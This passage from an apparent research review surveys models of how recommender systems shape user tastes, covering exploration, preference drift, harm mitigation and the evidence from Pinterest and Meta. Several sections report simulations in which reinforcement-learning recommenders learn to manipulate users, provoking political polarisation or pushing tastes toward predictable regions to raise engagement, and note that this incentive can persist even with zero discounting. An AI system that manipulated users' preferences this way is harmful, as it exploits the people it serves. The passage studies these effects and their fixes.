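Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model users whose tastes are fixed but unknown to the platform. At each visit, the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one of them or an outside option. Everyone values popular content at 1 and the outside option at 0. A small share p of users are fans of niche content and value it at (1 − p)/p, while everyone else values it at −1, so the average value of niche content across users is 0. The model adds random noise to each option's value at each visit, distributed so that the chance of picking an option of value V is proportional to e^V.

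The platform counts a visit as engaged if the user picks either recommendation. Two popular items produce an engaged visit with probability 2e/(1 + 2e), or 84.5%. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the probability falls to 75.5% for someone who isn't a fan. If 1% of users are fans, they value the niche at 99 and practically always pick it, so their rate rises to 100%. At any one visit, the niche item therefore lowers the engagement rate by 9 percentage points for 99 out of 100 users and raises it by 15.5 points for the remaining one.

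Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any given discount factor, if fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing the niche, so it never learns who the fans are. The fans' loss barely affects the engagement figures, because a visit that delights someone counts the same as one that mildly pleases them. In the 1% example, a fan's average utility per visit is about 1.9 with two popular items and about 99 with the niche.

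Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative that starts by showing everyone one item of each type. It continues for as long as the user's choices suggest they are a fan of the niche, and otherwise switches to two popular items. If fans would never pass over the niche item, a single refusal shows that the user isn't a fan. Non-fans pick the niche item by chance only 9% of the time, so for them the experiment lasts about 1.1 visits on average and the platform loses about a tenth of one engaged visit. The table compares this policy with always showing popular items, in the limit where fans are very rare.

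| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The platform loses engagement to the experiment only once, while the fans benefit at every later visit. As the discount factor approaches 1, this one-off loss becomes negligible relative to the discounted total, so engagement approaches its maximum and utility approaches what a platform could achieve if it knew each user's type from the start. Showing two items at once keeps the loss small, because a user who dislikes the niche can still pick the popular item.

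The table may understate how much a platform's patience helps fans, because it takes the share of fans to zero before making the platform patient. If the share stays at 1%, the same formulas imply that showing the niche first also raises engagement once the effective horizon exceeds about 62 visits. For a share of 0.1%, the threshold is about 630 visits. A patient platform that cares only about engagement would therefore look for fans of fairly common niches and neglect only those of the rarest.

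The 53% utility gain goes entirely to fans of the niche, and its size depends on the strong assumption that fans become more enthusiastic exactly as fast as they become rarer. If 5% of users valued the niche at 3 instead, a platform that recognised them immediately and added a niche item to every visit would raise average utility by only about 3.5%. The model also has just one niche. If a platform tested a hundred niches one after another in the same way, it would lose about ten engaged visits from a user who liked none of them.

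Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that has no information about how users value either type. It shows both types for a fixed number of visits and then only the type the user picked more often. When few people like the niche type and the discount factor is 0.999, this policy again loses very little engagement in exchange for a large gain in utility.

Users in this model keep visiting no matter how poorly the platform serves them. *Stay or Stray* (2026) also holds tastes fixed, but it lets the rates at which majority and niche users arrive change together with the recommender's model. If niche users respond to poor recommendations by visiting less often, they supply less of the data that could have improved those recommendations.

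### Users who have to discover their own tastes

A fan in that model recognises niche content as soon as it appears. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, drop this assumption. Their consumer has fixed tastes but must infer them from experience, and a provider chooses the bundles the consumer learns from.

The utility of a bundle is a known baseline, plus the amount of each good times its true value, plus noise. The consumer estimates the value of each good from all past bundles and how enjoyable each one was, using least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. The estimates change in response to surprise, the gap between expected and actual enjoyment.

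Suppose folk and pop songs are both worth 1 to a listener, but the listener believes folk is worth 0.9 and pop 1.2. From a playlist of two folk songs and one pop song, the listener expects 2 × 0.9 + 1.2 = 3 and gets 3 on average. The two errors cancel, so the listener can play such lists for years without any tendency to correct either belief.

A listener expects enjoyment of 3.9 from a playlist of three folk songs and one pop song but gets 4, and can't tell which songs made the difference. If they had previously heard each style once on its own, least squares would raise their estimate for folk to 0.927 and their estimate for pop, which was already too high, to 1.209.

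Della Lena and colleagues prove that consumers learn their tastes fastest when they consume one good at a time and each good appears equally often. In the long run, they learn the value of every good only if the bundles keep adding information about every combination of goods. A provider who knows nothing about a consumer's tastes can still slow learning, most effectively by repeating the mix that has dominated past consumption. Recommending what is already popular has roughly this effect.

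A seller may want a consumer to stay wrong about their own tastes. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist who sells in two periods, knows both the consumer's true tastes and their beliefs, and charges what the consumer thinks each bundle is worth. Suppose the consumer overrates one good so much that the seller can expect more profit from it than from any good if the consumer knew their true tastes. If future profit matters enough and experience is informative enough, the seller's best first bundle preserves or increases the overestimate. Only a seller who cares about later sales gains from keeping the consumer misinformed, so patience makes this seller manipulative, whereas in the model by Besbes and colleagues it reduces the loss from uncovering the user's tastes.

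Bundling can also help people discover what they like. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office, which introduced Excel to many people who had bought the bundle for Word. The confusion over credit probably applies less to a feed of separate clips than to a bundle, since viewers usually know which clip made them laugh. It is more plausible within a single item, as when someone enjoys a series without knowing whether the cast or the genre was responsible.

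People who are discovering a taste can look just like people who are acquiring one. Someone who becomes keener on cookery over ten videos may be finding out that they always liked it, or may be building a habit stock. A pause could help distinguish the two, because after several months without cookery, much of a habit stock would have faded, but a user who had discovered a taste would still know that they liked it.

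### Menus and remembered choices

Tastes that really do move are the subject of Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*. In each round the recommender offers a menu of k items out of n, and the user picks one. The user's state is a memory vector v, which records the share of past choices that went to each item. After t choices,

v(new) = ((t − 1)/t)·v(old) + (1/t)·(the item just chosen),

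where the last term stands for a vector with a 1 for that item and zeros elsewhere. Each item i has an appeal f_i(v) that depends on this memory, and the user picks it from a menu with probability

f_i(v) / (sum of the appeals of everything on the menu).

Agarwal and Brown allow many forms of f. This example has three types (comedy, cricket and cookery), menus of two, and an invented rule in which a type's appeal is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of memory. All types start with equal appeal.

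In round 1 the menu is comedy and cricket, and the user picks comedy. Comedy now has an appeal of 1 and the others 0.2. If the recommender offered the same menu again, the user would have only a 17% chance of picking cricket. In round 2 it offers cricket and cookery instead, which raises that chance to 50%, and the user picks cricket. In round 3 the menu is comedy and cricket, and the user picks cricket again.

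Agarwal and Brown's later paper adds forgetting. At each round the weight of every earlier choice shrinks by a factor h between 0 and 1, so the share of item i in memory becomes

v_i = (sum of h^age over past choices of i) / (sum of h^age over all past choices),

where the latest choice has age 0. The table follows the same three choices with and without forgetting. Memory shares are in the order comedy, cricket, cookery.

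| Round | Menu | Choice | Memory if all choices count equally | Memory if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comedy, cricket | Comedy | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | Cricket, cookery | Cricket | 50%, 50%, 0% | 33%, 67%, 0% |
| 3 | Comedy, cricket | Cricket | 33%, 67%, 0% | 14%, 86%, 0% |

After round 3, with all choices counting equally, the appeals are 0.47, 0.73 and 0.20. The recommender can't give each type a third of the next choices, because the user picks cookery only 30% of the time even if every menu pairs it with comedy, the weaker of its two rivals.

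Agarwal and Brown give a simple test of which mixes are possible at a given moment. To give item i a share x_i of choices, the recommender has to offer it in proportion to x_i/f_i, so less appealing items need more exposure. The mix is possible if

k·(x_i/f_i) / (sum of x_j/f_j over all items)

is at most 1 for every item, because nothing can appear on more than every menu. For cookery's third, the figure is 1.18.

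The 2022 paper guarantees good results only when compared with mixes that are possible whatever the user remembers. If every item always keeps enough appeal and the catalogue is large compared with the menu, these include a close approximation to every sufficiently even mix. Concentrated mixes often don't qualify. For example, if all types were always equally appealing, no type could get more than half the choices from menus of two.

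When all past choices count equally, early choices can also be impossible to undo in practice. After 1,000 choices without cookery, the user would have to pick cookery 1,000 times in a row before it made up half of their memory. Agarwal and Brown prove that no recommender can reliably match the best fixed plan for choosing menus, because that plan may require an early commitment that the recommender had no reason to make at the time. They see this as an argument for variety, since a varied history leaves more options open.

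Forgetting removes much of this difficulty. With h = 0.99, a run of 69 cookery choices fills half of memory, however long the user has been on the platform. The recommender can leave comedy off the menu until the user's interest in it fades, and build up an interest in something else.

If appeal also rises roughly in proportion to familiarity, almost any mix can then sustain itself. In the example, suppose the user's memory is 60% comedy, 30% cricket and 10% cookery. By the test above, comedy, the most heavily exposed type, needs to appear on 92% of menus, so the recommender can sustain this mix. Comedy's share can reach about 71% if the other two types split the rest equally. A recommender can confine users more narrowly when they are less willing to try something unfamiliar. If the minimum appeal were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the limit on comedy's share would be about 96%.

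These methods work well only if the memory is neither too long nor too short. If it lasts for nearly the whole interaction, the recommender can't shift it in time. If it is very short, tastes change before the recommender can measure them. The guarantee for users whose liking grows with familiarity is strongest when the effective memory is about the square root of the number of rounds, for example 100 choices over 10,000 rounds.

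### Why the closest match still changes the user

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* shows how a platform can narrow tastes even while it gives everyone the best available match. It represents each taste and each item as an arrow of length 1. The better an item matches a taste, the smaller the angle between the arrows, and the user's rating is the cosine of that angle. If p is the taste and q the item, watching the item changes the taste to

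p + η·(p·q)·q, rescaled to length 1,

where p·q is the rating and η sets how impressionable the user is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Let 0° stand for pure comedy and 90° for pure drama, and suppose the catalogue contains only two films, one at 20° and one at 60°. A user with a taste of 30° gets the film at 20°, the closer of the two. With η = 0.1, the gap between the user's taste and the film shrinks from 10° to 3.9° after ten viewings and eventually vanishes. If users start out evenly spread between 20° and 60°, those below 40° end up at 20° and those above end up at 60°. The paper calls this "mode collapse". It can happen without the population polarising into two opposed camps, since a catalogue with a hundred films would produce up to a hundred clusters.

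A platform that maximises engagement has little reason to prevent the collapse or to prefer one final taste over another. If it showed our user the film at 60° instead, the rating would start at 0.87 rather than 0.98, but it would still climb towards 1. The total loss from picking the worse film stays below a fixed limit, however long the user keeps watching.

A platform can avoid shifting a user's taste by randomly mixing films that pull it in opposite directions. For a taste of 30°, if the platform shows the film at 20° with probability 72% and the film at 60° otherwise, the average pull is zero. If the taste drifts, the mixture tends to pull it back. In general, the platform chooses the probabilities so that the original taste is the direction in which the mixture pulls most strongly (the leading eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ).

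This needs a suitable catalogue, with films on different sides of the user's taste and enough of them close to it. Films at 0° and 90° won't hold our user at 30°. Showing each half the time makes the average pull zero, but nothing brings the taste back after a chance run of comedies. The user also has to become less impressionable over time, or each new film will keep shifting their taste. And the platform has to measure the original taste without changing it much, which is difficult because every recommendation used to measure it also affects it.

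Keeping users' tastes fixed isn't obviously the right aim. Ana came to love language lessons, but if a platform had kept her tastes fixed, she would have gone on watching comedy.

### Amplification and retraining

In that model the platform can know what the user likes. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study from Harvard and Facebook, models the platform's estimate of the user's tastes and the tastes themselves as changing together. The recommender uses its estimate to score each item, shows higher-scoring items more often, and updates the estimate after each response. The user likes items with positive scores slightly more than the recommender predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. This drift is strongest for moderate opinions and weakens as opinions become firmer.

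Under mild conditions on the catalogue, Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the process has only one resting point, where the estimate shows no preferences. This point is unstable, and from any other start the estimated preferences grow stronger at every step. In simulations with film and song ratings, items split into those the user almost always liked and those they almost never liked, and recommendations concentrated on items that had matched the user at the start.

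Much of this follows from the definition of drift. The modelled user is always a little more extreme than the latest prediction, so when the recommender corrects its prediction, the user moves further out. A user whose tastes settled, or drifted back to a baseline, would not behave like this. The proof shows what happens if such drift continues, but it isn't evidence that people drift.

The simulations show how a recommender can find rare content for users inclined to like it. Even when problematic items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, their share of recommendations to these users kept rising. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones acted as a "bridge" to them. Deleting most of the problematic items didn't stop the effect, but making the recommender update its estimate of users' tastes more slowly reduced it.

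Facebook also ran an experiment on its video recommendations. It picked users for whom videos with borderline nudity made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For a random half of these users, it multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1. Each group had 37,000 users. Over three weeks, the treated group saw less and less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

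Showing less of this kind of content did not reduce interactions on Facebook over three weeks. Kalimeris and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that echo chambers can harm the user's experience. But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had drifted. The recommender may simply have overestimated how much of this content the treated users wanted, without any change in their tastes.

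Retraining can narrow consumption without that kind of drift. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation based on Amazon purchases and found that the loop between choices and retraining made each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), they added Last.fm music-listening records and reached a different conclusion about the diversity of individual consumption.

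In the 2026 simulation, a user takes each item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender then retrains on these choices. At the end, users with higher adoption rates may have more diverse consumption. But at any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity falls over time with every recommender tested. An analyst who compared heavy and light users of the recommender on a single day could conclude that recommendations broaden consumption, even as each user's consumption narrowed.

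It is less clear that the recommender causes the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the adoption rate mainly affects the level of diversity, not how it changes over time. When the simulated users choose independently, 80% of the items they consider are either popular with everyone or already in their own history. Such users might well narrow their consumption without a recommender.

### Harmful content that the platform never shows

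A platform can influence how much harmful content people consume even if it never recommends any. In Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, the user either accepts a recommendation or looks for something elsewhere, where harmful items are available. The chance of harm is therefore

(chance of refusing the recommendations) × (harmful share of what the user picks elsewhere).

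If tastes are fixed, the platform can't affect the second factor. It minimises harm by making its recommendations as attractive as possible, which also maximises clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding a harm penalty of any size to the platform's objective doesn't change the best policy.

The conclusion changes if people come to like what they watch. Suppose users accept a violent thriller 80% of the time and a comedy 70% of the time, and that 20% of what they pick elsewhere is harmful. With fixed tastes, the chance of harm is 4% with the thriller and 6% with the comedy. Now suppose the harmful share rises to 40% after months of thrillers and falls to 10% after months of comedy. The chance of harm becomes 8% with the thriller and 3% with the comedy. If the platform values avoiding one harmful choice more than gaining two clicks, it should recommend the comedy, but an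 analysis with fixed tastes would always favour the thriller.

To estimate such effects, Chee and colleagues used MovieLens film ratings to simulate users, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. At each step, a user's tastes moved partway towards the film they had just watched and partway back towards their original tastes. The table gives the long-run chances of a click and of a harmful choice for three of the five genres.

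| Genre | Random recommendations | Best policy if tastes were fixed | Policy that accounts for changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 49% click, 16.2% harm | 78% click, 7.1% harm | 81% click, 5.5% harm |
| Science fiction | 39% click, 12.9% harm | 75% click, 5.4% harm | 81% click, 3.7% harm |
| Fantasy | 22% click, 8.2% harm | 60% click, 4.0% harm | 65% click, 3.4% harm |

The policy in the last column does better on both counts because it recommends films that users come to like more and that don't resemble the harmful ones. Avoiding harm may still reduce clicks, though. The fixed-taste policy in the comparison is myopic, so it fails to gain some clicks as well as failing to avoid harm. A policy that accounted for changing tastes and maximised only clicks might get more clicks than either.

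The best policy has to consider recommendations and the tastes they produce together. Chee and colleagues prove that a platform can end up arbitrarily far from that policy if it instead finds the best recommendations for a user's current tastes, works out how those recommendations would change the tastes, and repeats. This method treats tastes as fixed each time it chooses recommendations, so the penalty for harm never has any effect.

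### When consumption narrows

With fixed tastes, consumption narrows when the platform shows only its best guess and the user can't easily reveal that the guess is wrong. Variety returns if the platform can experiment with little loss, which it often can by showing an unfamiliar item beside a safe one. A more patient platform usually preserves more variety because it has longer to benefit from what it learns, unless it profits from the user's mistakes, as Della Lena and colleagues' monopolist does.

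When tastes can change, the crucial assumption is how one more viewing affects the appeal of the same type of content. If appeal rises and the platform always shows the closest match, tastes narrow to whatever the catalogue happens to contain. Rising appeal alone doesn't guarantee this, because menus or a suitable random mixture can keep consumption varied. Rising appeal also lets a patient platform build up new tastes, as with the explainer videos that led to cricket. If appeal falls with repetition, as when listeners tire of rock, or if tastes return to a baseline, users themselves move back towards variety.

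## Systems that learn to change what users want

In the cricket example, the platform had a formula for how a taste for cricket forms and could calculate when building one would be worthwhile. Real platforms have no such formula, but software can find the same plan by trial and error, without anyone intending to change users' tastes. Three simulation studies published between 2020 and 2022 established this concern. Whether it applies to real platforms depends partly on how far into the future their systems optimise, which the companies disclose only in part.

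### Learning from delayed rewards

Reinforcement learning treats recommendation as a series of decisions. The state is the system's record of the user, such as recent recommendations and which ones the user clicked. The action is the next item or list of items to show, and the reward is a measure of engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The system searches for the policy with the highest return (the discounted sum of rewards).

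A standard method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each recommendation, it moves that estimate a little way towards

(reward just received) + g × (highest estimate in the new state).

In the cricket example with g = 0.95, if the system showed cricket often enough for its estimates to reflect the later gains, the estimates for a newcomer would settle at 22.48 for a cricket video and 22.36 for a comedy clip, so it would show cricket. With g = 0, it would show comedy, as the myopic policy did.

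The estimate for cricket ends up higher only because people who have watched some cricket engage more later. Users who are easier to engage bring in more reward, so the procedure gives a higher estimate to any action that makes users easier to engage, even though nothing in it refers to tastes.

Simpler algorithms also change users' tastes. A recommender that always shows the closest match can narrow them, and Lankireddy and colleagues find that an algorithm that assumes fixed tastes can polarise them, especially if it explores little. But these algorithms choose what to show without accounting for how a change in taste would affect later engagement, whereas training for long-run engagement favours recommendations that change tastes in ways that increase engagement.

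### A recommender that provokes its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a feed that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The system sees only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. A "strong left" user initially clicks 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that a left-wing user who sees right-wing posts becomes more likely to click left-wing ones, up to 75%. The same holds in reverse for right-wing users.

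A myopic policy that knew this user's tastes would never show a right-wing post, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking one and a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing post multiplies the chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring 0.7 + 17.9, or about 18.6. If only five posts remained, showing one right-wing post first would reduce the expected total from 2 clicks to 1.86.

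Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.999 on five types of user, and it learned to change what some of them wanted. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their responses to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts for a quarter of the session, and mainly left-wing posts after that. It did the opposite with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose preferences it could not change, the posts they liked. The system also used this strategy on types of user that were not in its training data.

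The study did not include a strictly myopic learner. One comparison was a simple rule that picked posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. This rule got about as many clicks as the trained system, although its random posts must have polarised some users by accident. Provoking users therefore brought little extra engagement, yet the system learned to do it in repeated training runs.

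Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting user tampering if, in some state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. The definition is precise, but it doesn't depend on whether users are harmed. It would also cover a platform that offered a user language lessons because she would come to love them.

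### Moving users to where they are predictable

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) directly compares a myopic recommender with one trained on long-run engagement. In its simulation, a taste is a direction on a circle. All users start near 130°, but users with tastes near 80° or 270° choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy.

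The table shows average totals per user. The second column shows the value of the items each user chose, judged by the tastes they had at each step, which is what engagement measures here. The third column shows the value of the same items judged by the user's original tastes, and the fourth by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
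|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what users watched had no value by their original standards. It had moved almost all users' tastes into one small region of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

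### Why a discount factor of zero may not be enough

Setting the discount factor to zero removes future rewards from the training objective, but it may not remove the incentive to change users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that other parts of the training process can bring the incentive back.

Their simplest test for this is a game that a program plays against its own past, either cooperating or defecting in each period. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 in the next period, much as building up a taste lowers engagement now and raises it later. A planner should cooperate if g is above ½, while a program with g = 0 should always defect.

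Ordinary learners with g = 0 almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. A program that cooperates now has probably been cooperating for a while, so it is benefiting from its earlier choices when selection happens. Selection therefore spreads cooperation, even though no individual program looks ahead.

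Even without this selection, Q-learning with g = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. A program that rarely changes its action mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −½ for defecting after defection. These rewards can make cooperation look better in the current period, even though switching to defection would always raise the immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article type raises that user's interest in it, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by changing people's interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. In 20 trials, population-based training with 20 copies of the recommender gave higher accuracy sooner, but the user base and users' interests changed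 faster, and interests changed more overall. Compared with other recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained this way produced larger shifts only above about 60% accuracy, and smaller ones at low accuracy.

The proposed fix rotates the programs between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each program's investments goes to the program that replaces it. This brought cooperation in the game close to normal levels in most settings, but did not work well in the news recommender.

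Platforms also select among models, by testing several versions of a ranking model and launching the one with the best results after some weeks. Each version usually keeps the same users throughout the test, so any changes it causes in them affect its results. Even if every version predicts only the next click, choosing by later engagement could favour one that makes users easier to engage. Krueger and colleagues did not test this effect, which is probably weaker than in the simulation because a company compares far fewer versions.

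All three studies were set up so that recommendations could change users. They show that standard training methods can find and use this opportunity when it exists, but they provide no evidence about how easily real people change.

### Subtracting a penalty

Carroll and colleagues propose predicting these shifts before launching a recommender and penalising the unwanted ones. Their method has four steps.

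1. **Learn how tastes move.** Train a model on past logs to estimate each user's current tastes from their history. The model has no direct record of tastes, so it learns by predicting which item the user will pick from a list. This requires an assumption about how tastes determine choices.
2. **Simulate two futures.** Let the model respond to the new recommender, adding each simulated choice to the history before making the next prediction. Then do the same with a reference policy that seems safe. Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks at random, and they also use the user's original tastes as a second reference.
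3. **Measure the departure.** Take the items the user picks under the new recommender. The departure is their value by the tastes it produces, minus their value by the reference tastes.
4. **Subtract a penalty.** Train the recommender to maximise engagement minus a multiple of the departure.

When each of the two departures is weighted by one third, this objective is exactly one third of the sum in the table. For the long-horizon recommender trained without a penalty, the departures are 7.57 from the original tastes and 8.58 from the random reference, so its score is 7.49 − (7.57 + 8.58)/3 = 2.11. The recommender trained with the penalty scores 5.35.

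The penalised version gets 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, and about 8% less than the unpenalised myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would voluntarily accept a 30% drop.

These results assume perfect knowledge of how tastes change. When the researchers instead used a model learned from logs, it still ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the performance of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. That recommender, trained on simulated users, had an estimated sum of 7.17 and a true sum of 3.36.

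### Choosing the reference

Someone has to decide which shifts in taste are legitimate, and this choice can determine what people watch. In the cricket example at g = 0.95, showing cricket for ever is worth 22.48 to the platform and showing comedy for ever is worth 20. Suppose the platform subtracts 0.3 times the departure of the user's taste from a reference. If the reference is the newcomer's original taste, the value of cricket falls to 19.34 and the platform shows comedy. If the reference is the taste that would develop under a recommender that picks cricket half the time, some growth counts as natural, so the value of cricket falls only to 20.91 and the platform still prefers it.

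Neither reference accounts for whether the user benefits. The penalty depends only on engagement, so it is the same whether cricket is an acquired taste or a harmful habit.

A random recommender isn't neutral either, because it reflects the catalogue. If nine tenths of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, the "natural" shift in tastes is towards gossip. Carroll and colleagues offer it only as a rough substitute for an unobservable ideal, a user who could see all the available content and fully control how their tastes developed. They add that any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones, which the method will penalise.

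Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss another option, which is to reward the system for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes. The system then gains nothing by changing the user, but someone who became interested in politics through friends would keep getting a feed with hardly any politics in it. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change people than create an incentive to keep them the same, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments. That seems the better aim, but their fix failed in the news recommender.

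### Adding a model of addiction

More recent simulations replace the drifting tastes with a user who is also learning. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, borrow this user from computational neuroscience. One part of the user repeats whatever has been rewarding, while the other plans using a model of what each action leads to. The value of an action is

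b × (value from planning) + (1 − b) × (value from habit),

so a low b describes someone who acts mostly out of habit. The simulated user can do something healthy, wait, or use social media. A brief visit has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have unpleasant after-effects.

The recommender keeps a running average of how well each type of content has done recently and adapts as the user changes, but it doesn't plan ahead. When engagement was its only objective, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over the healthy option, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform, and few users settled into moderate use.

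Livella and colleagues then added a second module, which earns a reward when the user stays away and a penalty when a visit lasts too long. This reduced addictive use, but many users eventually left altogether. The results improved when the engagement module learned more slowly, and improved further when both modules learned from every interaction, with more users alternating between social media and healthy activities. The pattern held with 16 types of content instead of four.

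Livella and colleagues conclude that their design reduces addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement. This seems too optimistic as a forecast, because the result comes from synthetic users in a very simple environment. A real platform would also need to recognise a harmful session while it was happening. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) also uses simulation, to examine how early a recommender could predict overuse from the data available to it.

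### What deployed systems optimise

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube, Meta and others had used reinforcement learning in recommenders by 2022 and reported significant gains. Public sources from 2025 and 2026 don't establish how widespread the practice has become. X's published feed code ranks posts by weighted predictions of users' immediate responses.

At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues decided against the usual reinforcement learning methods because they are hard to train and to deploy across different parts of the app. Their system uses ordinary prediction instead. For each image, it predicts immediate responses, such as a save, and engagement later in the session, discounting later actions. The ranking score is a weighted sum of these predictions. In the 2026 experiments on search, related images and notifications, the comparison models predicted only immediate engagement.

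The gains were small but statistically significant. In the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%. In notifications, the equivalent change raised weekly users by 0.11%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest experiment, with about 12 million users in each group over two months. Adding predictions of whether people would return to images they had saved increased clicks on those images by 0.95% to 1.42%.

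A system optimised over a single session is not directly rewarded for creating a taste that takes months to form. But engineers at Pinterest choose the weights separately, aiming to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. This adds a second layer of selection with a longer horizon, as in the work of Krueger and colleagues, though adjusting a handful of weights offers far fewer ways to change users.

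Pinterest also tried to broaden users' interests. When a user engaged with an image unlike any of their established interests, Wang and colleagues doubled that image's weight in training. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The engineers chose to broaden interests, so this isn't an example of an algorithm learning that changing users increases engagement. The result also doesn't show whether users developed new tastes or found images that suited tastes they already had.

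Meta publishes results but fewer details of its objectives. Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with increasing time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads in the third quarter of 2025. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations, and that video time on Facebook had grown by 9%. Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

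Li said that the Reels update uses more of each user's history to improve predictions. A system can use years of data to predict just the next click, so using more history doesn't mean it is optimising over a longer horizon. Meta also treats increases in reshares and time spent as signs that it is matching content to users better. That may well be right, but both would also increase if the system changed users to match its content.

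Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender has learned to shift its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The Pinterest and Meta results don't measure it either, because they report what people did, not what they would have wanted under a different system. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, since the companies control the data and have little reason to look.

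A platform could test whether a recommender changes what users want by randomly assigning them to two versions that differ only in how far ahead they optimise. After several months, it could show both groups the same varied selection of content for a few weeks and compare what they chose. A lasting difference would show that the longer horizon had changed users' tastes. To find out whether the system had learned to exploit this effect, researchers could retrain it on simulated users with fixed tastes and see whether its recommendations changed.

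## Competition between platforms and the response of creators

Most of the models so far have one platform choosing from a fixed catalogue. In Calvano and colleagues' model, for instance, rivals appear only as a factor that makes users less likely to come back. In practice, platforms redesign their apps in response to each other, and creators make what the platforms reward. To predict the outcome, modellers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody has a reason to change.

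### Three kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If two companies use autoplay in their video apps, and either would lose viewers by switching it off alone, they are in a Nash equilibrium even if both would prefer that neither used it.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a choice first, knowing how the followers will respond. For example, a platform announces that it will stop recommending channels with misleading titles, and creators then decide what titles to write.

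In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each strategy depends only on the current state and is a best reply to the other strategies from every possible state. For example, two competing apps might each choose videos based on a user's current habit stock, regardless of how the user acquired it or what the rival did last month.

Nash equilibrium does not specify how far ahead users look, since they maximise their own payoffs, which may give the future no weight. A Stackelberg leader must anticipate how the followers will respond, but the followers can be short-sighted. Markov perfect equilibrium requires more of users who are modelled as players, who must know how the state will change and plan as far ahead as their discount factor makes worthwhile. Modellers can instead treat users as part of the state, with no foresight. All three concepts assume that players correctly predict each other's strategies,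 whereas the curator in Knight's self-confirming equilibrium can remain wrong about hip-hop indefinitely.

### Competing to be addictive

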